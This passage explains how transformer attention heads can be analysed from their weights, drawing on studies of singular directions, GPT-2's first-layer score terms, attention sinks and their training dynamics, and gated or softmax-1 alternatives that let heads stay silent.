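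To see a concept in action when its dormancy comes from content, a researcher needs texts that contain something the direction reads. If the dormancy comes from routing, the texts already contain such tokens, and adding more won't help unless the head also attends to them. When the head attends to a sink, every direction that the sink doesn't match is dormant, possibly all of them. Missing content affects each direction separately, so in case C the head as a whole is still active.

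The query-key matrix also has directions with high gain but no input to act on, which *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls "spectrally large but data-inactive".

Some evidence from GPT-2 small suggests that gain is a poor guide to which directions matter. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed the model's attention and MLP matrices into singular directions and gave each direction a scaling factor between 0 and 1. They trained these factors to preserve the model's predictions on a given task while lowering as many factors as possible. One task uses sentences like "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", where the model should continue with "Jerry". With about 9% of the directions, the model got 70% of these right, compared with 79% for the full model. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values instead reproduced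 the full model's predictions much less well.

The other 91% may still have been active. When Ahmad and colleagues turned down a direction in a value-output or MLP matrix, they fed it the activations from a slightly altered prompt rather than setting its write to zero. A direction with the same large coefficient on both prompts would therefore count as unnecessary. The result shows which writes must vary with the details of the task, and it covers the query-key and MLP matrices as well as W_VO.

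### What the coefficient leaves out

A coefficient of 10.8 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the vectors around it. Before a head reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts each vector's average from its entries, rescales the vector to a standard size, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Gentile and colleagues fold the learned parts into the head's weights and leave out the rescaling, because it doesn't change a vector's direction. That is fine for labelling a direction, but rescaling does change the size of a coefficient. Suppose two tokens both match u_k at 30 before normalisation, which divides one vector by 10 and the other by 100. The head receives matches of 3 and 0.3. Anyone who computes coefficients from the raw residual stream therefore has to apply these divisors.

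The effect of a write also depends on the length of the vector it is added to, because the next block normalises the stream before reading it. A write of 10.8 units is a big change to a vector of length 20 but a negligible one to a vector of length 1,000. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the length measure of Kobayashi and colleagues to account for this, by comparing what attention brings in from other positions with what the position already held. An earlier method had assumed that the two counted equally. Across BERT and RoBERTa models, the extended measure gave different results from methods that covered only some parts of this computation.

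Normalisation can also remove part of a write entirely. It subtracts the average of the entries, which removes any component along the vector whose entries are all equal. CLIP's vision transformer normalises before every block and before the final projection, so that component has no effect on later blocks or the output. Gentile and colleagues remove it from the weights before decomposing them.

Then there are the bias terms. Ahmad and colleagues write out the full output of a head in a model that has them:

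```
y_i = b_V W_O + b_O / H + sum over j ≤ i of  A_ij x_j W_VO
```

Here b_V is a constant added to every value vector, W_O is the output half of W_VO, and b_O is a constant added by the whole layer, divided equally among its H heads. The equal split is a convention, since b_O doesn't belong to any one head. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the weighted sum of value vectors includes b_V exactly once, whichever tokens the head attends to. These constants therefore shift each coefficient by an amount that doesn't depend on the text.

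A formula without biases can miss a write that the head makes, since a head may write a steady amount of some concept regardless of the input. It can also report a write that the head doesn't make. If a sink's full value vector is close to zero in a model with value biases, the part that comes from the token nearly cancels b_V, and the formula includes only the token's part.

The formula does include cancellation between positions, but the total hides it. Matches can be negative, so if the head in the example put half its attention on a token with a match of 3 and half on one with a match of −3, c_1 would be 4 × (1.5 − 1.5), which is zero. Each token would contribute 6 units, in opposite directions. The ceiling would still be 12, so the bound alone would make this look like case A. Only the separate terms for each token would show that the head was attending to strong matches. Lengths measured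 token by token would mislead in the other direction, suggesting that the head writes a lot when the sum along v_1 is zero.

The coefficient also measures only the write itself, whose effect depends on the later layers. They may amplify the write, ignore it because none of their weights read that direction, or add its negative. Some writes can clearly affect the model's predictions. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found directions that favour "he" or "she", with activations that vary with the context. When they swapped in the average activation from contexts of the opposite gender and scaled up the singular values, nearly all of the model's pronoun predictions flipped. Because they used scaling factors as high as 20, the experiment shows what these directions can do when the writes are much larger than usual, and is weaker evidence about writes of ordinary size.

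Gema and colleagues, by contrast, found that some heads push strongly towards the correct answer, but mostly from parts of the text that don't contain the relevant fact. Disrupting these heads reduced the model's performance no more than disrupting random ones. This result may make the heads' writes seem less necessary than they are, because the disruption replaced each head's query with an average one and left the rest of the head intact. A head that writes much the same thing from many positions could have kept doing so.

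Gema and colleagues ranked heads by how much they write towards the answer, and again by activation patching, which measures a head's effect on the model's behaviour. The two top tens shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers therefore treat their top-ranked heads as a group that the model relies on collectively, and don't claim that each head matters by itself.

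## Predicting from the weights where a head will look

An analyst can't get the attention weights in the write coefficient from W_VO, but a head also has W_QK, which determines the score for each pair of vectors. If the analyst could read the attention pattern from W_QK, static analysis would cover both where the head attends and what it writes. The first layer is the easiest place to try, because its only inputs are embeddings, which are also weights.

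In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) analysed the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Detokenization is the step in which early layers rejoin split words. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", so a head that helps rejoin them has to attend from "tarian" to a token that is both related and close by.

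### Six terms in the first layer

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding of the token there. The first layer's input at position i is therefore (e_i + p_i) / n_i, where e_i is the token embedding, p_i is the position embedding and n_i is the number that normalisation divides by. Putting this into the formula for the attention score and multiplying out gives six terms:

```
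score(i, j) = [ e_i W_QK e_j^T + p_i W_QK p_j^T
              + p_i W_QK e_j^T + e_i W_QK p_j^T ] / (n_i n_j)
            + [ c e_j^T + c p_j^T ] / n_j
```

The vector c comes from the bias that GPT-2 adds to its queries. The key bias has no effect on the attention pattern because it adds the same amount to every score in a row, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Given two tokens and two positions, the weights determine everything in the formula.

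| Term | What it depends on | What Kamoda and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| e_i W_QK e_j^T | Both tokens | Favours related tokens in some heads and identical tokens in others |
| p_i W_QK p_j^T | Both positions | Goes up and down along the text, with high values nearby |
| p_i W_QK e_j^T, e_i W_QK p_j^T | One position and one token | Both affect attention less than the other terms |
| c e_j^T | The attended token only | Favours rarer tokens in head 7 (rank correlation with frequency −0.68) |
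| c p_j^T | The attended position only | Rises steadily along almost the whole text |

The token comparison in the first row ranks the whole vocabulary for any current token. For "iens" in head 7, the top two of the 50,257 tokens are " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the same head ranks " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" highest. Kamoda and colleagues checked these rankings against how often pairs of tokens occur together in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, head 7 scored 0.88 and head 1 scored 0.40. Head 1 gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, which seldom help complete a word.

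The two position terms favour nearby tokens. The last term in the table increases with position in the text, and the causal mask hides everything after the current token, so the most recent tokens score highest. Adding the position comparison and applying softmax gives each head a prediction that doesn't depend on the words in the text. At position 500, nearly all the attention should go to the last few tokens.

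Kamoda and colleagues then ran the model on OpenWebText and recorded the attention weights at position 500. Head 7 put most of its attention on the nearest tokens, much as predicted. Head 1 mostly attended to the current token itself, which the position terms had not predicted. They attribute the difference to the token comparison, which in head 1 ranges from about −50 to 100, while the position comparison stays between about −40 and 0. GPT-2 small divides scores by 8 before softmax exponentiates them, so a 40-point difference multiplies one token's attention relative to another's by about 150, and a 150-point difference by more than 100 million.

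The prediction for head 1 failed because it used only part of what the weights contain. An analyst who had included the token comparison could have predicted, without seeing any text, that head 1 would attend to the current token, because every token is identical to itself. The success with head 7 is also limited, because the recorded attention weights are averages over many texts. They confirm that the head prefers nearby tokens but don't show whether it picks out " sap" when it reaches "iens".

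With all six terms, the formula gives the first layer's attention exactly, because it is the same calculation that the model performs. But computing all six terms requires knowing which tokens are in the text.

The split also relies on features of GPT-2 that many newer models lack. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no biases in these layers, so the last two terms of the split disappear. Models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE) don't add position vectors to the token embeddings. Even for GPT-2, Kamoda and colleagues' account of detokenization is incomplete, because they don't explain from the weights what would switch off the preference for nearby tokens when a word is already a single token and needs no rejoining.

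### Pairs of features in later layers

From the second layer on, a head's input includes whatever earlier heads and MLPs have written, so there is no fixed list of vectors to try. Researchers can still look for the directions that W_QK responds to. Its singular value decomposition pairs a query direction a_k with a key direction b_k, and the score becomes a sum over the pairs (leaving biases aside):

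```
score(i, j) = sum over k of  σ_k (x_i · a_k) (x_j · b_k)
```

A pair contributes only when the current token matches a_k and the other token matches b_k. The contribution is the gain times the two matches, so a gain of 2 with matches of 3 and 4 gives 24. Two negative matches also give a positive contribution, so the pair responds equally to the opposites of both directions.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) argue in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that these directions tend to line up with the features a head uses. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that represents a property of a token and is used in the computation.

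They first tested this in a toy model where they could see the features. The model stored 20 features as directions in a 10-dimensional space and learned to recover the strength of each one from their sum. They added an attention head and trained it to attend from tokens with one particular feature to tokens with another. After training, W_QK had one large singular value, with its query direction along the first feature and its key direction along the second. In a larger model, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to detect 20 pairs of features. All 20 pairs lined up with singular directions, and pairs that required higher scores had larger singular values.

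Franco and colleagues also proved a result for a head that has to detect a single pair. If f is the feature in the current token and g is the feature in the other token, training leads to

```
a_1 ∝ G_f^-1 f        b_1 ∝ G_g^-1 g
```

The matrices G_f and G_g describe how the features that can appear in each token are spread out. If the features point evenly in all directions, each G is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular directions match the features exactly, but if the features bunch together, the singular directions tilt away from them.

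Features in real models seem to bunch together. Franco and colleagues estimated the amount of bunching in GPT-2, using directions found by sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into candidate features) as a stand-in for the true features. They then imposed similar amounts on the toy model. The average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75, even when the bunching was close to the highest level they had estimated for GPT-2. They consider this good alignment, though a cosine similarity of 0.75 still means an angle of about 41 degrees. An analyst who named such a direction after its nearest feature would ignore a lot of what it responds to.

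The true features of a real language model aren't known, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few terms of the sum should account for that token's higher score. They subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the attended token's score and split the difference by singular direction. They used sentences like the earlier one about Jerry and Mary, and studied heads that previous work had linked to this task.

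In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full difference, and the number fell during training. The results for GPT-2 were similar for most heads. This count can make a head look simpler than it is, because large positive and negative terms outside those few may cancel. But Franco and colleagues found the same concentration with a measure based on the absolute size of every term. The concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular directions while keeping the singular values, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The biggest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

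This is good, though indirect, evidence that the singular directions are meaningful in the heads studied, but some heads showed the effect only weakly. A head may also have more features to detect than dimensions. When this happened in the toy model, some features shared singular directions, although most directions still matched a feature.

Where alignment holds, an analyst can read from W_QK which features the head can compare. The analyst can't tell from the weights whether a text contains either feature, and the same is true for the read directions of W_VO. In the toy model, the terms were large only when the input contained the corresponding features. Franco and colleagues' method for finding features in real models therefore needs a forward pass on each prompt, and it splits the resulting activations along the singular directions.

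### Large singular values that change nothing

A feature can also be present without affecting where the head looks. If every token in a text matches a key direction equally well, that direction adds the same amount to all the scores in a row, and softmax cancels it. Sanyal and colleagues therefore rank the directions of W_QK by the singular value multiplied by a measure of how much real tokens vary along the query and key directions:

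```
importance of pair k = σ_k × sqrt( query variance × key variance )
```

They compared this with ranking by singular value alone, using each method to choose which directions to remove from some of a model's layers. The intact RoBERTa-base scored 70.81 out of 100 on questions about news articles. After low-ranked directions were removed from four middle layers, it scored 59.77 with the ranking that used data and 20.73 with the ranking by singular value, even though the latter kept about ten more directions per head. In a vision transformer, the two rankings differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. Weights alone can thus be a very poor guide to which comparisons matter, but they aren't always.

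Their formula can also give no importance to a pair of query and key directions that affects attention. This happens when every current token matches the query direction equally well, so the query variance is zero, but the tokens it could attend to differ along the key direction. The pair then makes every position favour the same tokens. The terms in GPT-2 that depend only on the attended token or its position have this kind of effect.

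### A broad prediction that held in vision transformers

Some predictions from the weights don't depend on particular tokens. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) compared each query direction in W_QK with its paired key direction. A head tends to match image patches with similar patches when the two directions point the same way, and with dissimilar ones when they are perpendicular. The average similarity between paired directions in a layer was high in early layers and generally fell in deeper ones.

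They compared this with attention maps from 16 models on 2,001 images, each showing a group of similar objects and one different object. In most of the models, patches in early layers attended mainly to objects of the same kind, while patches in deeper layers attended more to the background or the other kind of object. SimMIM, a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, was an exception in both analyses. Its weights and its attention maps showed a return to similar patches in the late layers, and this return disappeared from both after further training on image classification.

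That is a success for static analysis, though at the level of whole layers, not individual heads or images. Pan and colleagues also weighted each pair of directions by its singular value, assuming that pairs with larger values have more influence. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) partly supports this assumption. It found that a few of the top singular directions carry most of the interaction in a vision transformer trained with labelled images. The Pythia results suggest that it isn't safe to apply the assumption to language models. Pan and colleagues also left out the bias terms, although a query bias multiplies the key vectors and can change where a head looks.

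### Why a head's own weights aren't enough

The exact score for a pair of tokens is not enough to work out the attention weight, because softmax also uses the scores at all the other positions. Suppose a matching token has a score of 5 after scaling and every other token has a score of 0. With the pair of vectors and W_QK held fixed, the matching token gets 94% of the attention in a text of 10 tokens and 13% in a text of 1,000. If one of the other tokens in the 10-token text had a score of 8, the matching token would get less than 5%.

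What the two scores do fix is the ratio between two attention weights:

```
A_ij / A_il = exp( (score(i, j) − score(i, l)) / sqrt(d_head) )
```

The other tokens don't appear in this formula, so a static analysis of the first layer can establish that a head would give " sap" more attention than some other token at a given position, but not how much attention " sap" would get. For example, Kamoda and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the position embedding of a text's first token and the normalisation step give that token an unusually high score in the first layer, which could make it an attention sink. At position 500, however, nearby tokens can have even higher scores, and softmax then gives the first token little attention.

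Weights also limit how large a head's attention scores can be. Normalisation gives every input vector a fixed length, so in GPT-2 small, ignoring biases, no scaled score can exceed 96 times the largest singular value of W_QK. If that singular value were 0.01, the head could never give one token more than about seven times the attention of another. This limit would rule out sharp attention in a very weak head, but it is almost no help in predicting where a stronger head will attend.

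RoPE further complicates analysis from the weights alone because it rotates queries and keys by amounts that depend on their positions. As Sanyal and colleagues point out, this gives a head a different query-key matrix for each distance between tokens. The rotation happens inside the head's small query-key space, so it can't make the head read new directions from the residual stream, but it can change how strongly the directions it already reads interact.

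The deeper obstacle is that earlier layers produce the vectors that W_QK compares. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the input at each position is the sum of two embeddings and the outputs of 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLPs. That makes 145 × 145, or 21,025, comparisons between components, up from four in the first layer, where the only components are the embeddings. An analyst can look up only the embeddings in advance, because the vectors that the other 143 components write depend on the text.

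Static analysis can still find connections between layers. An induction head finds the right token by comparing the current token with what an earlier head has written about the token before each position. Elhage and colleagues showed that multiplying the two heads' matrices can reveal this link without running the model. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the middle-layer weights of three small character-level models, without their embeddings. In all 15 runs, its answer included the head that, according to measurements, copied earlier text. It also named English as the training language each time, although only one of the three models was trained on English.

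A link of this kind shows where the later head would attend if the earlier head had written the right information. Whether the earlier head writes it depends on that head's attention pattern, which depends on the text and any layers before it. The later head's W_QK is the same either way, so its weights alone don't determine where it will attend.

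## Attention sinks: how a head is pinned to one position

Attention to the first token is much easier to predict than attention to other positions. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and similar language models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. It does so whatever the text is about, even when it is a BOS token with no meaning of its own.

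The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. If the head spread its attention over ordinary tokens, the average it wrote could disturb the model's prediction. Attending to a token with a tiny value vector does less harm, and the first token suits this role because every position can attend to it. During training, the attention scores for this token grow while its value vector shrinks, and each change reinforces the other. Researchers call the shrunken value vector a value-state drain.

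### A toy task that produces sinks

Guo and colleagues studied this process in a transformer small enough to analyse mathematically. They trained it on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy, which uses 64 characters. Each sequence starts with BOS. After most characters, the next one is drawn from fixed probabilities that depend only on the current character and reflect how often pairs of characters occur in a small Shakespeare dataset. The exceptions are three triggers, "t", "e" and the space, which are followed by a copy of the character before the trigger. For example, "h", "e" is followed by "h".

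The model had one layer, with one attention head and one MLP. The MLP can learn the probability table because that part of the task requires only the current character. Copying requires information from another position, which only the head can supply.

The trained head attended to the previous character on triggers and mostly to BOS on all other characters. BOS had the shortest value vector. When Guo and colleagues removed the head's output, the model copied worse than random guessing would, but its other predictions were unaffected. When they removed the MLP's output instead, the other predictions became almost random, while copying stayed well above chance. The head was therefore active on the three triggers and dormant on the other 61 characters, and it could switch between these states from one character to the next.

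The model had almost fully learned both parts of the task after 1,000 training steps, but the attention scores for BOS kept rising and the BOS value vector kept shrinking long afterward.

### Why the scores keep growing

To explain this, Guo and colleagues simplified the model until only two things could change. One is α, the attention score that non-trigger characters give to BOS. The other is β, the value vector of BOS, which in this model has one entry per character and adds directly to the output scores. The non-trigger characters give every other token a score of zero. After a non-trigger character v, with M tokens in the text besides BOS, the output scores are

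```
log p_v  +  [e^α / (e^α + M)] × β  +  [1 / (e^α + M)] × (sum of the other tokens' values)
```

The first term comes from the MLP and is already the right answer. The second is what the head writes from BOS, and the third is what it writes from all other positions.

Suppose that all the entries of β are equal. The second term then raises every character's score by the same amount, which has no effect on the predicted probabilities. Only the third term does any harm, and once α is large, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−α). Near the best solution, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the remaining loss and its slope are both proportional to e^(−2α). Training by gradient descent therefore gives

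```
dα/dt ∝ e^(−2α)        and so        α(t) ≈ ½ log t
```

Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between α and ½ log t stays bounded. The ratio of BOS's attention to another token's is e^α, so it grows with the square root of training time, and training 100 times as long makes it about ten times as large. The growth slows but never stops, because softmax can't give the other tokens a weight of exactly zero.

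Now suppose α is large and fixed, and only β can change. Differences between the entries of β distort the prediction, so training removes nearly all of them and leaves the part the entries share. If β starts as a random vector, this shortens it by a factor of about the square root of the vocabulary size, which is 8 for 64 characters. The remaining vector has almost no effect on the output.

Guo and colleagues call this process mutual reinforcement. A small, constant value vector makes it safe to attend to BOS more, and more attention makes any remaining content in that vector more harmful.

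The proof covers each half of this process separately. When α and β can both change, the simplified model also has perfect solutions without a strong sink, because for any α, some β exactly cancels what the head writes from the other tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and note that, in practice, training still leads to a large α. One likely reason is that character counts vary in real sequences, while the proof assumes they stay the same. A fixed β can't cancel a varying sum, but a large α makes the whole sum small.

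In the full one-layer model, the scores for BOS grew roughly with the logarithm of training time between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. They then grew faster before levelling off around 100,000 steps, which the formula doesn't predict. Another experiment gives more direct evidence for the role of softmax. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't make the weights sum to 1, the model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps. The scores for BOS did not grow and its value vector did not shrink.

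### The same changes in OLMo-7B

OLMo-7B is a language model whose developers released its weights from many points in training. Guo and colleagues ran these versions on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and recorded what happened in layer 24. OLMo has no BOS token, so the first word acts as a sink, and in this text the full stop does too.

The share of attention on these sink tokens, averaged over the layer's heads, rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed between 0.9 and 1 until training ended at about 449,000 steps. All the tokens' value vectors shrank at first, but those of the sink tokens ended up much shorter than the rest. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the sink tokens' value vectors shrank while the attention scores for the first token rose, as the theory predicts. The scores seemed to rise roughly logarithmically, though Guo and colleagues consider the evidence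 for this inconclusive.

The theory also predicts that all non-trigger tokens will end up giving the sink nearly the same score. To test this, Guo and colleagues added 128 random tokens to the end of the text, one at a time, and recorded the scores that each gave to the earlier tokens. The scores for the sink tokens varied much less than those for ordinary words.

All of this comes from one very short text, where a head has few other positions to attend to, so 0.9 may be too high for longer documents. The curves also show only that the two changes happen together. The evidence that softmax causes them comes mainly from the toy model.

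### Large residual states from earlier layers

In most layers, sink tokens also have far longer residual-stream vectors than other tokens, a feature Guo and colleagues call a residual-state peak. In Llama 3.1 8B, BOS had this peak from layer 1 to layer 30.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these peaks form in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head's attention weight there is 1, and the heads of a layer together apply the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers of Llama 2 7B, this steers the first token's vector towards a particular direction. The MLP in the second layer then squares the vector's match with that direction and multiplies the result by a very large factor. This makes a few entries of the residual-stream vector enormous, sometimes in the thousands. Later layers typically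 add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these entries, so the peak lasts until an MLP near the end of the model adds its negative.

Almost any token can develop a peak if it comes first. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary did so.

Heads receive a normalised copy of each token's vector, so a vector's length alone doesn't attract attention. A sink token's vector has a few huge entries, and normalising it shrinks the other entries almost to nothing. The huge entries remain in nearly fixed proportions, so the heads receive almost the same input from different sink tokens. These tokens' key vectors, which the heads compare with the current token's query, usually lie in only one or two dimensions. In heads that form sinks, ordinary tokens' queries are closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens. *The Structural Origin of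 Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B the sink first appears in the same layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes longer.

To test whether peaks cause sinks, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their toy model and removed the first layer's output. The peak disappeared, and so did the sink and the value-state drain in the next layer. But removing the layer's output removes more than the peak. When they trained the model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of their usual optimiser, Adam, sinks formed without any peaks.

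Sun and colleagues found much the same at a larger scale. They trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, most of them on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design at a time. Adding a normalisation step at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. In another model, they replaced normalisation with a function that limits each entry separately. The largest activation was then 153, and the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) similarly reports that weakening the training signal passing through the value vectors suppressed the large activations but not the sinks. Standard models seem to use large activations to build sinks, but a transformer can form sinks without them.

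### A head pinned to BOS writes a constant

If a model starts every text with the same BOS token, its state at that position never depends on the text that follows. The first layer always receives the same input there. The causal mask stops the heads at BOS from attending to any other token, and the MLP processes each position separately, so the layer's output at BOS is also always the same. That output is the second layer's input, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

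Let x_BOS be this state, after normalisation, at the input of a given head, and let a_i be the attention that position i gives to BOS. The head's output is

```
y_i = a_i s + (1 − a_i) r_i        where    s = x_BOS W_VO
```

The vector s is constant, and r_i is the weighted average of what the head reads from all the other tokens. Wherever a_i is 1, the head acts as a bias term, writing s regardless of the text. Even if s is long, it carries no information about the text to later layers.

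An analyst can find s by running the model on BOS alone. If the head is pinned, its write coefficients are σ_k (x_BOS · u_k). This is a rare case where the analyst can know exactly what a head will write without any text.

Pinning also shows why a coefficient's size isn't enough to tell whether a concept is active. Suppose a head has a write direction labelled "capital cities" and its coefficient for s is 5. While the head is pinned to BOS, it writes 5 units of "capital cities" whether the text is a travel guide or a soup recipe. By the definition used so far, the concept isn't dormant, because the coefficient is far from zero. But the write has nothing to do with any capital in the text. To detect this, the analyst has to check whether the coefficient changes from one input to another.

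Real heads are never completely pinned, so the other tokens still contribute a little. The amount of s also varies with a_i, which could give later layers information about how strongly the head attended to other tokens, but not about what it read from them.

The argument is exact only for a causal model with a fixed first token. In a model like OLMo, the first token changes from text to text, but what the head writes may still be nearly constant because normalisation makes different sink tokens similar. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between sink tokens once the peak had formed.

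Sinks can also form later in a text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, ran the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 1,800 samples and counted the tokens that received more than five times the average attention. BOS made up 48.2% of these cases, full stops 28.5% and newlines 18.9%. According to Sun and colleagues, this punctuation attends mostly to itself in the early layers, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

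A full stop can attend to earlier words, so its value vector may not be constant. Su and colleagues report that in Llama 2 7B, the combined contribution of the sink tokens to each head pointed in almost the same direction at every position, which suggests that the vector is nearly constant.

CLIP's vision transformer has no causal mask, so every patch can take in information from the rest of the image. Sinks in vision transformers tend to fall on background patches with little content. The states of these patches can vary between images, so whether a head pinned to one of them writes a constant must be measured.

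### Rival explanations

Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models put surplus attention on the first token because nearly all later tokens can attend to it. The sink tokens' small value vectors support this, since surplus attention to them does little harm. Su and colleagues cite studies that found such vectors in BERT, vision transformers, Llama and OLMo. Designs that don't require attention weights to sum to 1 greatly reduce or remove sinks, which supports the proposal more strongly.

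Gu and colleagues (2024) studied when sinks appear during training and found that the optimiser's settings, the training data, the loss function and the architecture all affect them. In their view, a sink acts as a bias in the keys, which absorbs surplus attention without contributing to the values.

Sun and colleagues also found that training has a large effect on sinks. Changing only the learning rate moved the sink ratio between 18.6% and 51.5%, and doubling the training data raised it from 46.0% to 63.3%. Training a model only on predictions made after at least the first 1,024 positions lowered the ratio to 13.0%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, stayed at 10.1. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts, by letting some heads attend to nearby tokens instead of distant ones.

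Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks protect the model from over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the first token adds little to this blending. Barbero and colleagues support this with theory and experiments, and report that context length, the number of layers and how training packs documents together all influence sinks. Su and colleagues illustrate the idea by making a small change to one token and showing that it affects the other tokens less when the text has a sink.

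The context-length result from Sun and colleagues doesn't fit well with a simple version of this account. A longer context gives a head more tokens to mix, so one might expect training on late positions to make sinks more common. But they didn't design the experiment to test over-mixing, and the effect of long contexts may depend on other details of training.

The surplus-attention and over-mixing accounts are also hard to separate by experiment. In the first, a sink keeps the head from adding a harmful write, and in the second, it helps keep tokens distinct across the whole network. Any change that lets a head write nothing would provide both benefits, so if sinks disappear after such a change, the result fits both accounts.

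*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disputes the role of softmax and attributes sinks to the large activations, which collapse the first token's vector into a nearly fixed form and make its keys and queries very similar. It reports that sinks appear in the layers after these activations begin, and that an intervention on the activations weakens the sinks. This fits what Sun and colleagues found in standard models. The explanation is less convincing in general, because Sun and colleagues also trained models with many sinks and much smaller activations, and other researchers have removed sinks by changing the softmax.

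Su and colleagues treat most of these accounts as answers to different questions. Softmax explains why a head needs somewhere to put its attention, training explains how the sink develops, and large activations explain how the scores become so high. This is a sensible way to combine them, but the survey lists the training process in full-sized models and the cause of the shrinking value vectors as open problems. The theory of Guo and colleagues offers an answer to both, though they have proved it only for a toy model. (Readers who compare the two should note that the survey calls heads with sinks "active", which reverses Guo and colleagues' use of the word.)

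### Designs that let a head stay silent

If sinks are a workaround, they should become unnecessary once a head has another way to write nothing. One option is to add a constant to the denominator of the softmax, a change known as softmax-1:

```
A_ij = exp(z_ij) / (1 + sum over l ≤ i of exp(z_il))
```

Here z_ij is the scaled attention score. Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens and gives each a score of −5. Ordinary softmax would give each token 10% of the attention. With softmax-1, the ten weights add up to only about 6%, so the head writes very little. The extra 1 acts as an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero, almost like a sink token. Su and colleagues report that this change cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.

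Some models replace the 1 with a number that each head learns during training. Su and colleagues name two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Sigmoid attention instead computes each weight separately, so all of them can be small at once. Guo and colleagues note that Gu and colleagues found no sinks with it in models of up to a billion parameters.

An output gate leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

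```
y_i = g_i × (sum over j ≤ i of  A_ij x_j W_VO)
```

The model computes g_i from its state at position i, so it can suppress the head's output at one token and allow it at the next. According to Su and colleagues, the Qwen team's gated attention study compared more than 30 variants in models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use this design.

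Sun and colleagues tested which features of a gate matter, again with 7-billion-parameter models:

| Gate | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per head, computed from the current state | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One for each entry of a head's output, computed from the current state | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One shared by all heads, computed from the current state | 31.2% | 10.2 |
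| One per head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Computed from the position only | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Computed from the token's embedding only | 31.1% | 10.0 |

Sinks became rare only when the model could switch off each head separately, based on the model's current state. A gate that was the same for every input barely reduced sinks. This is good evidence that sinks act as an input-dependent switch, and that the model can predict text equally well with an explicit switch.

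*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a fixed setting isn't enough. In the paper's model, one token in each sequence carries a signal and the others are noise. Several heads are used to pick out the signal token, and the model averages their outputs. A head that doesn't suit the signal in a sequence adds noise. Giving that head a small fixed weight would reduce the noise, but it would also reduce the head's contribution to sequences where it is useful.

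They prove that standard softmax generally falls short of the best possible performance in this setting. Softmax-1 can reduce a head's output on some inputs and not on others. A new function, Bayes-softmax, divides each head's exponentiated scores by the average of all the heads' totals, so a head with low scores contributes little. It achieves the best possible performance in their model. The result supports switching heads off according to the input, but the model is much simpler than a language model because it has a single attention layer and its heads copy the tokens they read without transforming them.

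Su and colleagues point out that all these designs require training a model from scratch. Changes to softmax can also spread attention too evenly for tasks that need sharp focus, and they may not work with optimised attention code.

Removing sinks from a finished model is riskier, because its other weights were trained with the sinks present. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that removing sinks completely made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. Yu and colleagues reduced the attention on later sinks, one head at a time, and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Accuracy improved in more than 76.8% of cases, but it fell by as much as 0.39% for some heads.

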